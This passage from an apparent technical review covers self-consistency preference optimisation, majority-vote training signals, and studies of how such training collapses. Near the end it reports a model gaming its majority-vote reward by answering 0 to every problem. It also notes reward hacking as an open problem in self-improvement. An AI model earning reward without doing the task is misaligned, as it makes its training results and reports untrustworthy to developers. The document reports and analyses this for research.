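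*RobustFlow* (2025) applies the same idea to workflows for AI agents, which are plans made of linked steps. It converts each workflow into a standardised graph, counts identical graphs as votes, and trains with a loss adapted from ScPO. Exact agreement can therefore be used for outputs more complicated than a number, if a program can convert equivalent outputs to the same form.

For ZebraLogic, the seed model was Llama-3 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved completely, except for the last column, which gives the percentage of individual cells filled in correctly.

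| Model | All puzzles | Easy | Hard | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct (seed model) | 11.6 | 40.0 | 0.4 | 39.1 |
| IRPO with a reward model, round 1 | 11.3 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers, round 2 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 2.5 | 46.9 |
| ScPO, round 1 | 17.0 | 54.3 | 2.5 | 47.6 |
| ScPO, round 2 | 18.1 | 58.2 | 2.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 17.2 | 52.1 | 3.6 | 42.9 |

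ScPO raised the overall score by 6.5 points, or 65 more puzzles solved out of 1,000. About 50 of those 65 came from the roughly 280 easy puzzles, which are no harder than a puzzle with three houses and three features. On the 720 hard puzzles, the trained model solved 18, up from roughly three before training.

Prasad and colleagues highlight in the abstract that the trained model outperformed the much larger Llama-3 70B. It solved nine more puzzles overall, a difference that could be chance, and the larger model still did better on hard puzzles. Fine-tuning on majority answers came within 1.3 points of ScPO, so rejected responses seem to have mattered less here than on GSM8K. Training with the reward model raised cell accuracy by 3 points but slightly lowered the number of puzzles solved. The researchers attribute this weak result to the puzzles being unlike the reward model's training data.

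Voting also has an advantage over reward models for picking an answer at inference time. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each puzzle from GPT-4o. The model solved 31.7% of puzzles with a single response, 38.0% when voting selected the solution, and 33.9% when a reward model selected it. The voting method favoured the table whose individual cell entries were most common among the samples. This method can distinguish between solutions even when no two tables match completely, which might let ScPO use more of the large puzzles.

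Newer models have scored much higher than these. Lin and colleagues report 24.9% for Llama-3.1 70B and 81.0% for OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The highest score on LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard is 97.3%, achieved by a model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### What "without gold labels" covers

The unsupervised version of ScPO chooses and rejects responses without using gold answers, but the experiments still used gold answers and other human work in several ways. *Position* (2026) discusses the same issue in computer vision, where human supervision enters supposedly unsupervised training through the data and the learning objectives.

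For both mathematics benchmarks, Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 training problems with their gold answers as a development set. They saved the model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the version that scored best on this set. They also used the set to choose the vote threshold. The gold answers never entered the loss, but a developer without any would have to guess when to stop training and which settings to use. The results on MATH show that a bad guess for the threshold can wipe out nearly all of the gain.

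ZebraLogic had no development set, so the researchers trained for the number of passes that had worked best on MATH. The length of training therefore still depended indirectly on MATH's gold answers.

The model in training also had help with the new problems. In the general description of ScPO, it writes them itself, but in the mathematics experiments Llama-3 8B Instruct wrote them, using human-written problems as examples. The researchers had rejected Llama-3 8B Instruct as a starting point because it may have been trained on gold answers. It supplied no solutions for ScPO to imitate, but a base model might have written worse problems, and on MATH the new problems made up most of the training data.

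For ZebraLogic, the model trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, and on about 2,000 additional puzzles in each round that were rewordings of them. In the example in the researchers' prompt, Peter, Eric and Arnold become Molly, Shannon and Kelly, and their favourite drinks become favourite foods, while the logic of the clues stays the same. This training gave the model practice on the test puzzles that Llama-3 70B did not have.

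A further experiment on GSM8K gives some idea of how much training on the test problems might help. A third round with the original training problems reached 64.2%, and a third round with the test problems, again without answers, reached 65.4%. The difference is small, but only the third round used test problems, whereas all the ZebraLogic training used test puzzles or rewordings of them. A program generates the ZebraLogic puzzles by filling in a table at random and then removing clues as long as only one solution fits, so a test on newly generated puzzles could show how much of the 6.5-point gain carries over.

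## When agreement can replace a correct answer

ScPO used no gold answers in its loss and still nearly matched IRPO, so the majority answer must have been right often enough to train on. How often it is right depends on the model's accuracy and on whether its mistakes tend to produce the same wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of voting

Take a problem with only two possible answers. If each response is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number $K$ of responses is correct with probability

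$$V_K(p) = \sum_{c=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{c}\, p^c (1-p)^{K-c}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $c$ correct responses. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 34.6% chance of three correct responses out of five, a 25.9% chance of four and a 7.8% chance of five, so its majority is correct about 68% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, its majority is correct only about 32% of the time. Larger samples widen the gap, to about 85% and 15% with 25 responses. So with two possible answers, voting helps on problems the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest.

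Most problems have many possible wrong answers, which favours the correct one because wrong responses tend to be split among several answers. Suppose again that the model is right 40% of the time, but that no two of its wrong responses agree. Two correct responses out of five are then enough to win, so the correct answer wins outright about 66% of the time, compared with 32% when all the wrong responses agree.

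Voting can pick a wrong answer when many responses make the same mistake. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model might often stop at 24, the number sold in May, and forget to add the 48 from April. If 50% of its responses end in 24 and 40% in the correct answer, 72, the vote will usually pick 24, and more samples make that more likely.

### How well votes tracked correctness in ScPO

Prasad and colleagues used the test sets' gold answers to measure how closely votes tracked correctness. Their measure was Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 if correct responses always have more votes than incorrect ones and 0 if votes carry no information about correctness. With eight responses per problem, it was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.92 on ZebraLogic and 0.68 on MATH. On GSM8K, it rose from only 0.39 with two responses to 0.89 with 16.

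The researchers suggest that MATH scored lowest because it is hard, which makes consistent answers rare, but the number of possible answers probably matters more. ZebraLogic was about as hard for its seed model and scored highest. Two wrong tables for a large puzzle hardly ever match, whereas different mistakes on a MATH problem can easily lead to the same small whole number. These figures also cover only the most and least common answers to each problem, and votes are likely to be a poorer guide to correctness for the answers in between.

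Voting also ordered responses more reliably than ArmoRM, the reward model in the ScPO experiments. On all three benchmarks, ArmoRM ranked an incorrect response above a correct one more often than voting did. On ZebraLogic, voting put 12.3% more pairs in the right order. Part of voting's advantage is that it produced more ties, and ScPO ignores tied pairs.

Agreement became a weaker signal of correctness as training went on. The average vote share of the winning answer rose with every round on every benchmark. Prasad and colleagues suspect three causes: the model became more accurate, preference training made its responses less varied, and ScPO trained the model to give the majority answer in a single response. Greater accuracy does not seem to be the main cause with Llama-3, because accuracy under voting fell between the first and second rounds, from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7%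 to 24.6% on MATH, although greedy accuracy rose on both. A given vote share was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer after the second round than before it. With Llama-3.1, however, accuracy under voting rose by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Even a good vote mislabels many problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training on a wrong majority answer often does little damage, even though it might be expected to reinforce the mistake. They studied online reinforcement learning with GRPO and a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to each response that matches the most common answer in its group and 0 to the others.

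Each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, a set of small changes to the model's weights that would make that problem's rewarded responses more likely. Training adds up the batch's gradients and updates the weights once. Because all problems share those weights, an update for one problem also changes the model's responses to the others. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and it matters only if many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

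The majority-vote update differs from the gold update only through problems whose majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split that difference into two parts. One part lies along the gold update and merely makes the step longer or shorter. The other points sideways and changes where the model goes. If $R$ is the length of the sideways part relative to the gold update, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

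Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction whose majority answer is wrong. The terms $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the sideways errors and the gold gradients, respectively. The terms $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the directions of those errors and gradients, respectively, align across problems, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

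Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, the errors have the same norm as the gold gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to one another, $R$ falls from 0.22 in a batch of 256 problems to 0.04 in a batch of 10,000, because the correct signal accumulates while the errors largely cancel. If the errors are as well aligned with one another as the gold gradients are, $R$ is 0.35 in the smaller batch and cannot fall below 0.30 at any batch size.

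Real majority-vote errors were almost unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training, the gold gradients of two problems with correct majorities had an average cosine of 0.022, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the errors, the average cosine was 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards produce.

Wilson and colleagues compared whole updates by computing the gold and majority-vote updates from the same responses. They split the problems into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. Gold updates from different halves also differ, so the cosine between them is the baseline. The last column of the table removes noise from the choice of problems, and sampling error can push its values slightly above 1.

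| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On all five models, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the gold update, within the margin of error. But the researchers had to leave out problems where every response was wrong, because gold answers give no training signal on them. This gap is important because majority voting still trains on those problems, always towards a wrong answer.

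A further test compared random errors with systematic ones. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of the gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosine stayed at 1.01. When they reversed the same share but targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. At about 30%, the targeted reversals produced an update that pointed slightly away from the gold one (−0.13), while random reversals still did no visible harm. A learned reward model scored 0.982. Wilson and colleagues attribute this small but measurable shortfall to the model's preference for certain kinds of response on every problem. ArmoRM may have had a similar weakness in the ScPO experiments.

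The cancelling also explains how training on majority votes can help a model answer problems that its own majority got wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce.

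Gold answers still gave the better model. On all of MATH-500, a vote among 64 responses was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes and 84.5% after training on gold answers. The gains for single responses were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with gold answers. ScPO also trailed IRPO by more under voting than with greedy responses. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so errors within a single update cannot fully explain it. Over nine steps, the errors of successive updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The problems with no correct response may also contribute.

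These training runs were short and used only one model, from the Qwen family. Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues also did not test DPO. ScPO trains on batches of only 16 pairs, fewer than the 40 to 50 problems at which the shared signal began to dominate in Qwen3-4B-Base, but errors can also cancel over successive batches.

### Collapse in longer training

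Longer runs with majority-vote rewards have failed badly. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several small models on 1,024 problems each. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it gave the final answer 0 to every problem, and because all its responses agreed, each earned the full reward. In one case it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, then answered 0.

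Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training on mathematics, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Whether a model improves seems to depend largely on the seed model's earlier training. When Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of the same Llama model further on mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, it improved under majority-vote rewards.

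In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) analyse a single problem with two possible outcomes, correct and incorrect. Training a model on its own majority answer drives its chance of being correct towards 1 if that chance starts above one half, and towards 0 if it starts below. This follows from the vote arithmetic above, because each update moves the model towards whichever outcome usually wins the vote. The analysis treats all wrong answers as one, which is the worst case for voting. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) find that with many possible answers, a model trained this way settles on whichever answer was most common at the start, even if it had less than half the votes.

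Both analyses treat each problem in isolation, so neither includes the help from other problems that Wilson and colleagues measured. But shared weights can also do harm. Ding (2026) argues in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that shared weights explain why a model ends up giving the same answer to everything, and why larger training sets make this more likely. Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more.

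In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and $z_i$ measures how strongly the model prefers one of them on problem $i$. It changes over time as

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

$F(z_i)$ is the push towards the answer that is currently more likely on problem $i$, $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly a shared parameter, such as a general bias towards one answer, affects every problem. If each answer is the more likely one on half the problems, the average push is zero. Random sampling soon upsets this balance, and the imbalance then reinforces itself as long as most problems are undecided. With three samples per problem, a problem is undecided when each answer has a probability between 21% and 79%.

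With $N$ problems, each receives only a $1/N$ share of the training. Adding problems therefore makes each one take longer to settle, which gives the bias they share more time to grow. In one set of simulations, collapse became more likely than not above about 536 problems. Models that started out confident never collapsed.

Ding's other evidence comes from a very small Transformer that compared sums of digits. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse. Forecasts based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the danger, so developers cannot yet use the theory to determine how many problems are safe. The theory is compatible with the results of Wilson and colleagues, in which errors were nearly unrelated but had a small common component, because a bias too small to matter in one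 update could still grow over hundreds.

All of these works study online reinforcement learning, whereas ScPO ran for only two or three offline rounds, with fixed votes and weak majorities filtered out, so the collapses do not refute its results. They are relevant to attempts to extend ScPO with many more rounds or constant updates, as later work did for training on gold answers.

### Proposed remedies

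One remedy is to take the votes from a different model. In Co-RL, two models train together, and each is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. In the simplified analysis, both settle on the correct answer whenever their chances of giving it add up to more than 1. A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore learn from one that is right 90% of the time, whereas training on its own votes would push it toward a wrong answer. Yang, Bian and colleagues improved four models by 3.0 to 7.9 points on average over seven benchmarks by combining different model families with reworded questions. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes.

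*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects two sets of answers to each problem, one from the model and one from a temporary copy. Before the copy answers, one training step makes it less likely to repeat the model's responses. The answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares becomes the label. For example, an answer whose share drops from 60% to 10% scores 0.17, while one that stays at 30% scores 0.30. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over eight benchmarks was 50.9%, compared with 50.2% for ordinary majority voting and 53.5% for gold answers. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method gained 3.6 points over majority voting and came within 0.1 points of gold answers.

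RESTRAIN (2025), which Weston co-wrote, uses the full spread of the model's answers instead of only the most common one. It penalises overconfident responses, and also problems on which the model's answers show little agreement.

A bonus for rare answers can keep the model's responses varied. Hwang and Hwang found that the bonus prevented collapse on MATH-500 and kept more correct answers among the samples, but lowered the accuracy of single responses. They also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. Ding rewarded a small Transformer for balancing its answers across problems. The model stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

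### Weston's view of the limits

In their December 2025 paper, Weston and Foerster list open problems for each kind of self-improvement. For models that train on their own output, these include reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task, and drift away from human reasoning. For models that supply their own rewards, the problem is checking that their judgments are reliable. ScPO belongs partly to both groups, since the model writes the responses and its votes determine which ones to reinforce.

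Weston and Foerster object to making autonomy the goal of self-improvement research, though they do not conclude that the research should stop. They think autonomy is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They propose building AI systems that do research with people, from choosing problems and designing benchmarks to running experiments and analysing errors. In their view, people who take part at every step have more chances to notice a badly specified goal and change course. They also expect such teams to make faster progress, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things. Their position paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches.
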